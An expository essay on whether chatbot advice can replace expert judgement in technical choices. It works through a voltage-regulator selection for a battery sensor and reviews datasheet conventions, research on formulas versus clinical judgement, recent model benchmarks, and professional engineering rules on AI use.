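# Chatbot advice on technical choices, and whether it can replace expert judgement

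## What a technical choice involves and what replacing an expert would mean

A technical choice means selecting components, materials, products or software to meet stated requirements, such as a chip for a circuit board, a plastic for a housing or a library for a program. Engineers and others who could not decide alone used to ask a colleague, a supplier's support desk or a consultant. Many now ask a chatbot, which is a language model that people use through conversation. A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text, and it answers questions by producing a likely continuation of the text it is given. People ask chatbots which part to buy, whether one part can replace another and whether a proposed design will meet its requirements once built.

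Mistakes can be expensive. *DRCY* (Dumont, Herbert and colleagues at the company AllSpice, 2026) says that a connection error missed in a circuit board review costs tens of thousands of dollars and causes weeks to months of delay, because the company has to manufacture the board again. *LLM-Driven, Datasheet-Aware Automated Hardware Compatibility Verification* (Qiao and Dick, 2026) cites an industry average of 2.9 such repeats per project, at $44,000 each.

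Experts avoid these mistakes through training, experience and, often, knowledge that nobody has written down. The easiest way to see how much of this a chatbot would have to supply is to look at one small choice.

### From requirements to a decision

A wireless sensor runs on two AA batteries. Its electronics need a steady 1.2 V, but the pair of batteries supplies 3.0 V when fresh and 1.8 V when nearly empty. A voltage regulator, a chip between the batteries and the electronics, turns the falling battery voltage into a constant lower one. To choose the regulator, the designer states the requirements, lists candidates, finds their specifications, compares them, weighs the questions the comparison doesn't settle, and decides. A specification here means a stated property of a product, such as its supply voltage, together with the conditions under which it holds.

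Texas Instruments' *TPS7A02 Nanopower IQ, 25-nA, 200-mA, Low-Dropout Voltage Regulator*, the manufacturer's document for one candidate, includes a requirements list for almost the same device. The requirements are an input of 1.8 to 3.0 V, an output within 1 percent of its nominal value (1.0 V in this example), a load of 10 mA and surroundings no hotter than 70 °C. The list leaves out how much of the time the sensor draws those 10 mA, so somebody has to think to ask. If the sensor draws them continuously, 2,500 mAh batteries run out in about ten days whichever regulator the designer buys. If it wakes for one second every ten minutes, its average draw is about 17 µA (millionths of an ampere), and the regulator's own consumption matters a great deal.

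Two more candidates are the MCP1700 from Microchip Technology and the AP2112, which Diodes Incorporated's *AP2112 600mA CMOS LDO Regulator with Enable* (2017) describes.

| Regulator | Recommended input voltage | Own consumption with no load, typical | Output current |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPS7A02 | 1.5 to 6.0 V | 0.025 µA | 200 mA |
| MCP1700 | 2.3 to 6.0 V | 1.6 µA | 250 mA |
| AP2112 | 2.5 to 6.0 V | 55 µA | 600 mA |

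The conditions matter as much as the numbers. The TPS7A02's figure of 0.025 µA, which Texas Instruments prints as 25 nA in the document's title, applies when the regulator supplies no current. At a load of 10 mA, the chip consumes about 0.25 percent of the load current, or 25 µA, which is a thousand times as much. Qiao and Dick describe a designer doing the same work for a whole sensor board, with its microcontroller, sensors, power modules and radio, which means searching hundreds of pages and spending hours on each tentative design.

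Now the comparison. Only the TPS7A02 accepts the batteries all the way down to 1.8 V. Microchip's front page recommends the MCP1700 for devices with two or three batteries, but its range ends at 2.3 V, when two alkaline cells still hold some charge. The accuracy requirement is harder. One percent of 1.2 V is 12 mV, and for outputs below 1.5 V Texas Instruments guarantees the TPS7A02 only to within 15 mV at 25 °C and 20 mV over the full temperature range. So the best candidate has no guarantee of meeting the requirement. The same gap runs through the manufacturer's own worked example, which asks for 1.0 V within 1 percent and selects this very chip. (A note above that part of the document excludes it from the component's specification and disclaims its accuracy.)

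The designer then weighs the remaining differences. The requirement can be relaxed if the sensor's electronics tolerate 5 percent, but not if the 1.2 V serves as the reference for a measurement. Consumption matters less than it appears to in the table. For the sensor that wakes every ten minutes, replacing the TPS7A02 with the MCP1700 raises the average drain from about 17 to 18 µA, and with either chip the batteries would fail from age before they ran down. The AP2112 raises the drain to 72 µA, and the batteries would last at most four years. The 64-fold difference in the headline consumption figure is therefore almost irrelevant to the choice between the TPS7A02 and the MCP1700, which depends instead on the last half volt of the batteries, the price and what the supplier has in stock. The designer either picks a chip or goes back and changes the requirements.

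### Reading a datasheet

Most of those figures come from datasheets, which are manufacturers' documents that specify a component and can run from a couple of pages to several hundred. The front page is partly advertising. The engineer James Bryant compares two chips from one manufacturer's catalogue that are both described on their front pages as "low power", although one dissipates 1.5 µW and the other 1.5 W, a million times as much. The tables inside are more dependable, but a newcomer can easily misread their conventions.

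Two of the tables look alike but mean different things. The TPS7A02's input voltage limit is 6.5 V under "absolute maximum ratings" and 6.0 V under "recommended operating conditions". Above 6.5 V the chip may suffer permanent damage. Between the two limits it probably survives, but it may not be fully functional and may become less reliable, as Texas Instruments warns in another component's datasheet. Four fresh alkaline batteries in series, at a little over 1.5 V each, supply a voltage between the two limits, so an adviser who mistakes the absolute maximum for the recommended limit will approve them.

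Some specifications are also more certain than others. With no load, the TPS7A02 typically consumes 25 nA at 25 °C, and the guaranteed maximum is 46 nA at that temperature and 60 nA up to 85 °C. The table gives no maximum between 85 °C and the chip's limit of 125 °C. Analog Devices' *Typically Testing "Typical" in a Typical Manner* (2015) states that "typical on an IC data sheet means NOT TESTED" (an IC is an integrated circuit, or chip). The typical value is a statistical figure for the group, and any single chip may be worse. Manufacturers also define the word differently. Keysight, which makes measuring instruments, uses it for performance that at least 80 percent of its products reach. For an amplifier whose error averages close to zero, Texas Instruments (2022) sets the typical value one standard deviation from the mean, so that about 68 percent of units fall inside it.

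A minimum or maximum is a stronger promise, because the manufacturer rejects units that fall outside it. But a manufacturer can guarantee a limit without testing it. Diodes Incorporated tests the AP2112 in production only at 25 °C, and guarantees its behaviour at other temperatures "by design", meaning from its knowledge of how the circuit behaves.

One datasheet usually covers a family of parts with different specifications. Every regulator needs its input voltage to stay above its output voltage, and the smallest workable gap is called the dropout voltage. The front page of the TPS7A02 datasheet gives a maximum dropout of 270 mV, but that is for the 3.3 V version. The table inside lists 650 mV for the 1.2 V version. If the sensor drew the full load of 200 mA, the regulator would therefore need an input of 1.85 V, slightly more than the nearly empty batteries supply. At 10 mA the dropout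 falls in proportion, to about 33 mV, and the design works. The pin assignments also vary by package. Pin 1 is the output on the four-pin X2SON package of the TPS7A02 and the input on the five-pin SOT-23 package.

When a part is out of stock, people ask whether another will do. Two parts are pin-compatible when they have the same connections in the same positions, so one fits a board laid out for the other. The AP2112 and the TPS7A02 are pin-compatible in their five-pin packages, with input on pin 1 and output on pin 5. The AP2112 would fit the battery sensor, but it would consume about 2,200 times as much current while the sensor sleeps and would be outside its recommended range once the batteries fall below 2.5 V. The reverse swap can also fail, because the TPS7A02 supplies only a third of the AP2112's current. Diodes Incorporated sells the AP2112 in two versions, R5 and R5A, which have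 the same package but with two pins swapped, so an order code that is off by one letter can stop a board from working.

Manufacturers use stricter terms for replacement, but they define them differently. In Altera's *What is the difference between pin-to-pin compatibility and drop-in compatibility?*, a drop-in part must match in both pins and operating voltage. MaxLinear's *Cross Reference Search* sorts its suggestions into three grades: a drop-in with possible minor differences, a drop-in with possible major differences that may require changes to the circuit, and a "functional alternative" for new designs.

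### Memory, search and supplied documents

A chatbot can get a specification in three ways, and each can go wrong differently.

The chatbot can answer from memory. During training, the developer's software adjusts the model's billions of internal numbers until its predictions fit the training text. The model has no table of components to look things up in. What it learned about the TPS7A02 is spread through those numbers, mixed with traces of hundreds of similar regulators, and the chatbot writes the figure that best continues the sentence. This may work well for the headline 25 nA, which many web pages repeat. But the 60 nA maximum appears in one row of one table, so the chatbot may give an invented specification, a property stated as fact though no source gives it for that product. The model's memory also stops at the date of its training text, so it doesn't include later datasheet revisions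 or current prices.

A chatbot can search the web by sending a query to a search service, which returns pages whose text is added to the model's input alongside the question. The answer can then be only as good as those pages, which may be a distributor's summary, a forum post or an old copy of the datasheet. Even the manufacturer's site can mislead. Diodes Incorporated's current product page for the AP2112, *600MA CMOS LDO Regulator with ENABLE*, lists a 2.8 V version and an adjustable version in its opening text. The table below that text omits both and lists only the five fixed voltages in the 2017 datasheet. A chatbot that reads this page could reasonably answer that a 2.8 V version exists or that it doesn't.

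The user can also supply the document, which will contain the right numbers, but the model may not receive all of them. According to Qiao and Dick, chatbot services typically split long uploads into pieces and pass on only those that seem relevant to the question. This is a form of retrieval, which means finding passages in documents and giving them to the model so that it doesn't have to answer from memory. Related specifications are often far apart in a document, so the model may receive the 270 mV from the front page of the TPS7A02 datasheet without the table that lists 650 mV for the 1.2 V version, or without the footnote specifying a load of 200 mA for both. Extracting the text can also corrupt the numbers. Software that reads the text behind the circuit diagram in the AP2112 datasheet finds "1mF" for a 1 µF capacitor, a value a thousand times too large.

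Some systems combine the routes. DRCY, the review system that Dumont and colleagues built, takes a part number from the circuit diagram and looks for the datasheet through a distributor's catalogue service or among files the customer has uploaded. An ordinary chatbot may use all three routes in one reply, taking the input range from the upload and the price from a search, and relying on memory to say that the part is popular. Unless it cites its sources, the reader cannot tell where each claim came from.

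### Three senses of "replace"

Suppose the chatbot recommends the TPS7A02 for the sensor. Whether it has replaced an expert depends on what "replaced" means, and people who argue about this often use the word differently.

Replacing an expert may mean giving the same verdicts as an experienced designer when asked the same questions. This is the easiest meaning to test, but also the easiest to satisfy by luck. A chatbot could approve the 1.2 V version for batteries at 1.8 V because it took the dropout voltage to be 270 mV. The verdict is right for a load of 10 mA, but the 270 mV figure belongs to a different version, and by the same reasoning the chatbot would approve a design at 200 mA that is not guaranteed to work. Qiao and Dick guard against this when they mark automated checks by counting a correct conclusion as an error if it rests on a wrong specification.

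Replacing an expert may mean producing equally good outcomes, which here are sensors that work, last for years and cost no more than they should. Agreeing with the expert doesn't ensure this. A designer who trusts the manufacturer's worked example and a chatbot that repeats it will both approve the regulator for an accuracy of 1 percent, and some of the boards may still be off by 15 mV. Outcomes can also be good when the chatbot and the expert disagree. If the chatbot picks the MCP1700 and tells the owner to change the batteries at 2.3 V, while the expert picks the TPS7A02, both sensors can run for years.

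Replacing an expert may instead mean taking on the same responsibility. Texas Instruments ends its datasheet for the TPS7A02 voltage regulator with a notice that its resources are for skilled developers, who are "solely responsible" for selecting the product, testing the design and meeting the applicable standards. The same words appear under its *Cross-reference search*, a tool that suggests replacement parts automatically and is provided "as is". Even if such a tool matched the best engineer on every part number, the buyer would still be responsible for the result. A consultant who is wrong about the regulator, by contrast, can be held responsible by a client and sometimes by a court. This difference matters in uses such as smoke detectors, which Texas Instruments lists among the applications for the TPS7A02.

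People who disagree about chatbot advice tend to mean different things by replacing an expert. Some think a language model can take over the evaluation wherever its verdicts and outcomes are as good as an expert's. Others think a qualified person must still make the decision, however good the model's answers become, because somebody has to understand the case and be accountable for it. Still others trust neither the model nor the person as such, but rather a procedure that others can check. Qiao and Dick describe this as "transforming engineering information through traceable verification stages".

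## The case for letting a model take over expert evaluation

Decades before chatbots could give technical advice, psychologists compared expert judgement with calculation and found that calculation usually did at least as well. People who think a language model can take over expert evaluation can build on that research. They also cite recent tests in which models match or correct professionals, and they point out that experts are expensive and often unavailable.

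### Formulas against clinicians

In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared two ways of predicting outcomes such as how well a student would do. In clinical prediction, a trained person combines the information in their head. In statistical prediction, a fixed rule combines it, usually by multiplying each item by a weight and adding the results. In every study, the rule did at least as well as the people.

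*Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1989) drew on nearly 100 comparisons and reached the same conclusion. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled 136 studies. Meehl says clinicians did better in no more than 5 percent of those studies, in a later preface to his book quoted in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. The paper's own figures are less lopsided. Depending on the method of analysis, the formula was substantially more accurate in 33 to 47 percent of the studies and the clinician in 6 to 16 percent, and the rest were close to ties. Ties still help the case for replacing experts, because a formula costs almost nothing to run.

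The formulas often predict poorly too. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, describes admissions to a graduate programme at the University of Oregon. The admissions committee's ratings correlated at 0.19 with the ratings the faculty later gave the same students, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. A formula based on test scores, grades and the selectivity of each student's college reached 0.38. Both correlations are low, and the committee's is based on only 23 students.

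Dawes argues that experts know what to look for but are bad at combining what they find. He cites a study by Einhorn (1972) in which doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, all of whom died. The doctors recorded specific features and then rated the overall severity of the disease. Their overall ratings had almost no relation to how long the patients lived, but a formula using the features the doctors had recorded did predict survival time.

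### Why a formula can beat the expert it copies

Those formulas used weights fitted to real outcomes. More surprisingly, a formula fitted only to an expert's past judgements can still predict outcomes better than the expert.

Suppose an engineer estimates what percentage of circuit boards will still work after five years. The engineer considers only whether the board's regulator has a comfortable voltage margin and whether it has a comfortable heat margin. The numbers here are invented.

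| Board | Engineer's estimate | Formula | Actually still working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither margin | 32 | 20 | 30 |
| Heat margin only | 28 | 40 | 45 |
| Voltage margin only | 48 | 60 | 60 |
| Both margins | 92 | 80 | 75 |

The formula comes from the engineer's estimates and doesn't use the last column. The two estimates for boards with a voltage margin average 70, and the two for boards without it average 30, so the engineer treats this margin as worth 40 points. The same subtraction gives 20 points for the heat margin. All four estimates average 50, which puts a board with neither margin at 20. The formula is therefore 20 + 40V + 20H, where V and H are 1 if the board has the margin and 0 if it doesn't.

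The engineer generally thinks that a heat margin helps, but rated boards with only that margin below boards with none. Perhaps that estimate came at the end of a long day. The formula applies the same weights every time, so it misses by 5 points on average, while the engineer misses by 12. (The example is rigged so that the engineer's slips cancel out exactly. With real judgements some of them stay in the weights, so the method needs many past cases.)

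Alternatively, the two margins may reinforce each other, and the engineer's estimate of 92 may have reflected real knowledge of that. A weighted sum can't express this knowledge, so the formula would lose it. So the copy beats the expert only if the expert's slips cause more error than losing this knowledge would.

Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, measured both effects. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists had judged whether 861 psychiatric patients were psychotic or neurotic, using 11 scores from a personality questionnaire. Goldberg fitted a formula to each psychologist's judgements and compared the psychologists and the formulas with the patients' diagnoses. The typical psychologist reached a correlation of 0.28 and the typical formula 0.31. Goldberg's equation for the formula's advantage is:

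advantage = G × Rₑ × (1 − Rₛ) − C × √(1 − Rₑ²) × √(1 − Rₛ²)

Rₛ measures how closely a weighted sum reproduces the psychologist's judgements, and Rₑ measures how closely the best weighted sum predicts the diagnoses. G is the correlation between those two sums. C is the correlation between the parts of the judgements and the diagnoses that the sums leave unexplained, so it measures any insight that the psychologist's weighted sum misses. For the typical psychologist, the first term, the gain from consistency, was about 0.07, and the second, the loss of insight, was about 0.05.

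The formula's advantage disappeared when Goldberg averaged all 29 psychologists' judgements of each patient. The average reached 0.35, and a formula fitted to it reached 0.33. Averaging also removes slips, but it requires 29 psychologists to judge each patient.

Dawes and Corrigan then tested how much the copied weights contribute. They first replaced these weights with random ones, keeping only the direction of each (higher grades count in a student's favour, for instance), and then with equal weights. The table gives the correlations with the actual outcome.

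| Prediction | Judges | Formula copied from the judges | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Student grades, judges in Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Student grades, judges in Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Later faculty ratings | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |

The judges of student grades were graduate students, so those two rows are weak evidence about experienced experts. Still, equal weights beat the judges and their copies in every row. The judges' exact weights added nothing, and most of the value came from choosing sensible variables and adding them up consistently.

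Dawes also describes a product choice made this way. In 1974 the Denver police wanted new handgun ammunition, and civil liberties groups objected to the bullet the police chief recommended. When the researchers Hammond and Adelman asked policymakers what the bullet should achieve, they said it should stop a person from firing back without causing serious injury or endangering bystanders. Ballistics experts rated the available bullets on each of these points, and the researchers weighted the points equally. The bullet with the highest score was better than the existing one on every point, and the city council accepted it. A different choice of weights could hardly have led to a bad result, because any weighting would have selected one of the eight bullets that no other bullet beat on both effectiveness and harm.

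### From formulas to chatbots

In all these examples, people gave the formula the same measured variables for every case, and in the prediction studies the researchers knew how each case turned out. *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor* (Dawes, 1972) limits the claim to "codable" outcomes and predictors, meaning ones that people can put into numbers. A person who asks a chatbot to recommend a regulator may supply no figures. The chatbot then has to find the specifications as well as weigh them, and the research on formulas doesn't test that first step.

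A chatbot also lacks the perfect consistency that gave the formulas their advantage. Its software normally chooses each next word partly at random, so, like one of Goldberg's psychologists, it can answer the same question differently on two occasions. The user could ask it many times and combine the answers, which costs far less than hiring 28 more psychologists. That would remove errors that vary from one answer to the next, but not an error the chatbot makes every time, such as taking the wrong dropout voltage from the datasheet's front page.

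The older research therefore supports the narrow claim that a machine can weigh the options once it has correct specifications and agreed requirements, though it can miss exceptional facts, such as the broken leg in Meehl's best-known example. Anyone arguing that a chatbot can do the whole job needs evidence about language models themselves.

### Professional work

OpenAI built a test called *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) to compare models with working professionals. It contains 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. The occupations include mechanical engineering, according to TechRadar's *Claude just beat GPT-5, Gemini, and Grok in real-world job tasks*. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files such as design drawings or spreadsheets, and the finished product, which takes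 a professional an average of seven hours to produce.

For 220 of the tasks, other professionals in the same occupation ranked unlabelled products, some made by people and some by models. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. The blinding was imperfect because a model's style could identify it, and one model, Grok, occasionally included its own name.

In the first results, from October 2025, graders rated the work of the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, as good as the professional's or better 47.6 percent of the time. *GDPVAL* (Arora, 2025) discusses a figure of 70.9 percent from two months later, which the news site Aigazine attributes to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Thinking. Aigazine gives 74.1 percent for the more powerful GPT-5.2 Pro. Those models are now a year old, and their successors probably do better. In September 2026 the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis ran GPT-6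 Astra on GDPval tasks and found that it needed 24 turns per task, compared with 60 for Claude Fable 5.1, but this measures efficiency rather than quality relative to a professional.

These percentages record preferences, which depend partly on appearance. Claude Opus 4.1 did particularly well on formatting and slide layout, while GPT-5 did better on accuracy. The tasks also include all the information the worker needs, and they exclude work that relies heavily on unwritten knowledge. So they don't test whether a model would notice a gap like the one in the battery sensor's requirements. When Patwardhan and colleagues gave a model less context, it performed worse.

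A bigger problem for the argument is that GDPval tests how well models produce work, whereas someone who asks whether a design is sound wants an existing design judged. Experiments on design evaluation test that directly, but GDPval includes one relevant result. OpenAI trained a model to grade the work, and it agreed with the human graders 66 percent of the time, while they agreed with one another 71 percent of the time. By that measure the automated grader was almost as good as another professional, although Patwardhan and colleagues don't consider it a full substitute. The comparison is also a weak test, because the professionals often disagreed with one another.

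Models score much lower on a newer test that includes hardware and chip design. In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) chose fields where they expect the most capable models to be worth the most money, and the best model scored 12 percent. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra has since taken the lead. The 12 percent isn't comparable with GDPval's 74 percent, because GDPval scores a model against a professional's work. Still, the low score suggests that a high score on typical office work is a poor guide to how well a model handles difficult engineering.

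### Research calculations

Physics offers stronger evidence because its answers are right or wrong regardless of what graders prefer. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished problems from specialists in theoretical physics, with answers nobody could look up or guess. A world expert in the relevant area could typically solve one in about a day or less. GPT-6 Astra, which could search the web and run programs, solved 49 of the 50 at an average cost of $2.33.

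The model's score was lower at first because Chandra and colleagues had marked several more of its answers wrong. When the specialists looked again, they found subtle errors in their own solutions, and the model's answer was correct in each case. A model that agreed with the specialists' original solutions would have scored worse against the corrected answers.

The study also weakens the objection about inputs. Astra still solved 46 problems without web access, although many of them required formulas from the research literature that the problem statements didn't supply. Chandra and colleagues conclude that the leading models have memorised large parts of that literature.

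Specifications may be harder to recall than formulas. A physicist or a model can often rederive a half-remembered formula or check it against others, but nobody can derive the TPS7A02's guaranteed maximum of 60 nA from general principles, because Texas Instruments chose that limit.

Some of the models' errors also resemble those people make with datasheets. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 took formulas for a five-dimensional problem from a published paper and applied them to a four-dimensional one, much as a careless designer might use a figure for the wrong version of a chip. Claude Opus 5.5 found a relevant paper and used its starting values instead of the ones the problem specified, a mistake it didn't make without web access.

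Each agent attempted the full set only once under each condition, so small differences between scores may be due to chance. The models were also given fully defined problems. Chandra and colleagues say that physicists still have to decide which questions are worth asking and turn them into calculations. A designer has similar work to do before there is a requirements list to check.

### Cost, disagreement and access

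A model that costs $2.33 a problem can be attractive without being better than an expert. Patwardhan and colleagues estimate that models could save professionals time and money on GDPval tasks. But the savings in their main scenario depend on keeping the professional, who reviews each result and redoes the work if the model keeps failing.

A client also doesn't get the ideal expert. The most accurate of Goldberg's psychologists reached a correlation of 0.39 and the least accurate 0.14, and a client who hires just one may not know which kind they have. So the fair comparison for a chatbot is the expert the client could find and afford.

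Many people have no expert to ask. A hobbyist building one battery sensor won't hire a consultant to choose the regulator, so the chatbot only has to improve on the hobbyist's own guess. If the hobbyist would have picked the AP2112 because it supplies the most current, a chatbot that suggests the MCP1700 prevents an unnecessary drain on the batteries, even if some of its figures are slightly wrong. Businesses are also using chatbots more. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI found that weekly requests to its most advanced models per active business user rose 3.5-fold between April and November 2026, with technical departments leading. Those users probably have colleagues they could ask, so the increase is better evidence that chatbots are fast and convenient than that experts are scarce.

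The argument from access is weaker when the advice changes what a person attempts. Someone who builds a smoke detector because a chatbot approved the design might otherwise have bought a tested one. The homemade detector then has to be better than the tested one, which is a much higher standard than improving on the hobbyist's own guess.

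## The case for keeping the decision with a qualified person

If the homemade smoke detector fails, it may harm neighbours who never saw the chatbot's advice. People who want a qualified person to make such decisions argue that experts know things no datasheet contains, and that somebody has to be accountable for the result. Better models could weaken the first argument but would leave the second largely unchanged.

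### When an expert's intuition deserves trust

In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein tried to reconcile two opposing views of expert intuition. Kahneman had spent much of his career on experiments in which intuition failed. Klein had studied fire commanders, who made good decisions although they usually considered only one plan. They recognised a fire as similar to earlier ones, imagined carrying out the plan that came to mind, and changed it if they foresaw a problem. Kahneman and Klein had expected to disagree, but they agreed on most points.

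In "Conditions for Intuitive Expertise" (2009), Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein concluded that skilled intuition is a form of recognition, and that it deserves trust under two conditions. The environment has to be regular enough for the available signs to predict what happens next. The expert also needs long practice in that environment, with quick and clear feedback. Burning buildings are fairly regular in this sense, but share prices aren't, so a trader can have decades of experience and still learn very little from it.

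Kahneman and Klein cite a 1992 review by James Shanteau, who found real expertise among test pilots, physicists and grain inspectors, but poor performance among clinical psychologists, college admissions officers and stockbrokers. Goldberg's psychologists and the Oregon admissions committee, who did worse than formulas, therefore worked in fields where people learn poorly from experience. Their results are weak evidence that a formula would also outperform an engineer who sees how each design turns out.

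But engineers don't see how all their decisions turn out. A circuit designer learns within days whether a new board starts up, but may never learn whether it still works after ten years, because by then the customer has thrown it away or the designer has changed jobs. Kahneman and Klein call expertise in only some parts of a job "fractionated expertise" and think it is normal in most professions. Confidence is a poor guide to accuracy, so the designer may feel equally sure about the dropout voltage and the product's lifetime but deserve much less trust on the lifetime. Engineers may be better than most at knowing their limits. In Klein's experience, they tend to refuse questions outside their field and name a colleague who knows more, though this is an impression from fieldwork, not a measurement.

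Kahneman and Klein also expect algorithms to outperform people on tasks so predictable that people fail only when their attention lapses. Checking that a battery's 1.8 V meets a regulator's minimum input voltage is one such task. The argument from intuition doesn't justify keeping a person for that step, so it has to rest on the parts of a choice that are harder to write down.

### Knowledge that nobody has written down

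The philosopher Michael Polanyi argued in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". People can recognise a face among thousands, for instance, without being able to explain how. The sociologist Harry Collins found something similar in engineering in the early 1970s, when he followed British laboratories trying to copy a new kind of gas laser. No laboratory succeeded from written instructions alone, and those that did succeed had personal contact with people who had already built a working laser.

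Choosing components also depends on knowing how they hold up in use. In the early 2000s several manufacturers sold aluminium capacitors that measured correctly when new, then swelled and leaked after a year or two inside a computer. A technician who had replaced a few hundred had a reason to avoid them that a designer could not find in the datasheets. Software can also test well and then fail in use. *AI as Normal Technology* (Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) describes a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, that looked accurate in the developer's own validation but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals.

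Kahneman and Klein describe experienced nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who noticed that infants were developing dangerous infections before blood tests came back positive. The nurses couldn't explain at first how they knew, but researchers worked out which signs they had used by questioning them about particular infants. Some of these signs were missing from the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. A model trained on that literature would not have learned the missing signs, and it might have applied the adult ones to infants.

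The end of that story also supports the other side, because the researchers turned the signs into a training programme for new nurses, and anything people can put into a training programme can also go into a model's training text. Technicians likewise listed the suspect capacitor brands on web forums, where a chatbot can find them. So this kind of knowledge gives experts an advantage only until somebody interviews them or they post it themselves.

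Collins later separated knowledge that people could write down but haven't from knowledge that they absorb only by living in a community. He doubted that machines could acquire the second kind, because they don't take part in social life. Language models make this less clear, because they learn from an enormous record of how communities talk. They probably pick up from it that "low power" on a datasheet's front page means little. Most knowledge of component failures could be written down. The greater obstacle is that companies keep their return rates and test reports private, so neither an independent consultant nor a chatbot can see them.

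### The broken leg

Meehl, a leading advocate of formulas, also gave critics of formulas a strong example. Suppose a formula gives a 90 percent chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, and then we learn that the professor has just broken a leg. Any sensible person would disregard the formula. Nobody could have built the broken leg into it, because such accidents are too rare in the past cases for anyone to estimate a weight for them.

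The requirements for the battery sensor could also omit a fact that changes the decision. The list in Texas Instruments' datasheet sets a maximum temperature of 70 °C but no minimum. Suppose the owner plans to hang the sensor in a freezer at −20 °C. All three regulators tolerate the cold, but alkaline batteries deliver only part of their charge at that temperature, so the estimates of battery life no longer hold. The designer should probably switch to lithium cells, but would not discover this by comparing regulators, however carefully.

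A formula has no place for such a fact, but a user can type it into a chatbot. The effect of cold on alkaline batteries is well known, so a current model told about the freezer would very likely mention it. Meehl's example is therefore much weaker against a language model than against a weighted sum. The remaining difficulty is that the user, who knows about the freezer, may not realize that it matters. An experienced designer would ask where the sensor is going, or visit the site. A chatbot can ask too, and the user can tell it to list its questions before it recommends anything, but a user who doesn't know that something is missing has little reason to do that.

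Experts who can override a formula also tend to do so too often. Dawes, Faust and Meehl warned in 1989 that clinicians see too many exceptions, so their corrections do more harm than good overall. A broken leg is a convincing reason to override a prediction that someone will go to the cinema, because the fact is certain and its effect is obvious. An engineer who rejects a regulator because "we had trouble with that brand once" may not be sure what went wrong or whether it matters for the current choice.

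Noticing what a requirements list leaves out is an open-ended task, because nobody has a complete list to check the answer against. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily verifiable results and its performance on open-ended ones. The evidence comes from AI research, where expert reviewers rejected papers that AI agents had produced. If the gap extends to engineering, a chatbot would be good at checking the 70 °C limit and worse at noticing that the list has no lower limit. That extrapolates from quite different work, which also tested whether agents could carry out a whole project, a much harder task than asking a designer one good question.

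### Responsible charge

The argument from responsibility has a legal basis. In the United States, each state licenses professional engineers, and the law requires a licensed engineer to sign and seal the plans for works such as bridges and many buildings. Engineers may seal only work done under their "responsible charge".

The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) defines responsible charge as "being actively engaged in the engineering process, from conception to completion". The engineer has to make the engineering decisions personally or supervise the people who make them. An engineer who reviews finished drawings but took no part in the design is not in responsible charge. Read literally, this forbids an engineer from approving a design that a chatbot produced alone, even after checking it carefully.

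NSPE's Board of Ethical Review applied the definition to AI in Case 24-2, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*, published in 2025. An environmental engineer, whose mentor had just retired, used AI software to draft a report on a groundwater contaminant and a set of plans for changes to groundwater infrastructure. The engineer checked the report's key facts against journal articles but gave the plans only a cursory review. The client then found that the plans had misaligned dimensions and left out safety features that local regulations required.

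The board judged the engineer competent and accepted how the engineer had checked the report, but faulted the report because the engineer had put the client's private data into the software without permission and hadn't cited technical sources. It called the handling of the plans unethical because the engineer had sealed them without keeping responsible charge. The board compared AI to an engineering intern. It said the engineer should set guidelines and constraints before the work starts, challenge the suggestions, and accept a result only after understanding it. This is more practical than the literal definition of responsible charge, since it lets software do much of the work as long as the engineer directs it.

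An engineer who treats the chatbot like an intern when choosing components would write the requirements, including the temperature range, and ask it for candidates. The engineer would then look up the specifications that decide the choice, ask why the chatbot rejected the alternatives, and make the decision. Typing "which regulator should I use?" and approving the reply would not be enough, even if the reply was right.

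The same document describes a 1998 case in which the board considered an advertisement for a CD-ROM. The advertisement promised to make designing any construction project as easy as clicking a mouse, even for an engineer who had never designed a highway. An engineer bought the disc and began offering design services in a field where they had no experience. The board found this unethical because the engineer lacked competence, regardless of the disc's quality.

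### What professional bodies ask of engineers who use AI

Other professional bodies agree with the NSPE on the main point. The American Society of Civil Engineers' *Policy Statement 573* (July 2024) says that AI "cannot be held accountable" and that it cannot replace an engineer's training, experience and judgement. These claims need separate support. The first concerns the law and would hold even for a perfect model. The second depends on what models can do, and the society offers no evidence for it. Models have also improved greatly since the statement was issued.

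Engineers Europe's *Advice Note on AI* (2026) likewise leaves the final decision with the engineer. Engineering New Zealand's *AI in professional practice* says that AI can check for load combinations or building code clauses that engineers have overlooked, but can't make engineering judgements. The two are hard to separate, because noticing an overlooked load already takes some judgement.

Licensing bodies turn the principle into duties, some of which concern competence. The Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors' *Policy Advisory Opinion Regarding The Use of Artificial Intelligence Software by Licensees* (2024) allows engineers to use AI, but not for projects in which they lack established competence. ASCE (2025) gives a reason for such a rule, warning that overreliance on AI may tempt engineers to work beyond their competence. The rule lets engineers use a chatbot to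 save time in fields they know but not to supply expertise they lack, even though many other people use chatbots for that purpose.

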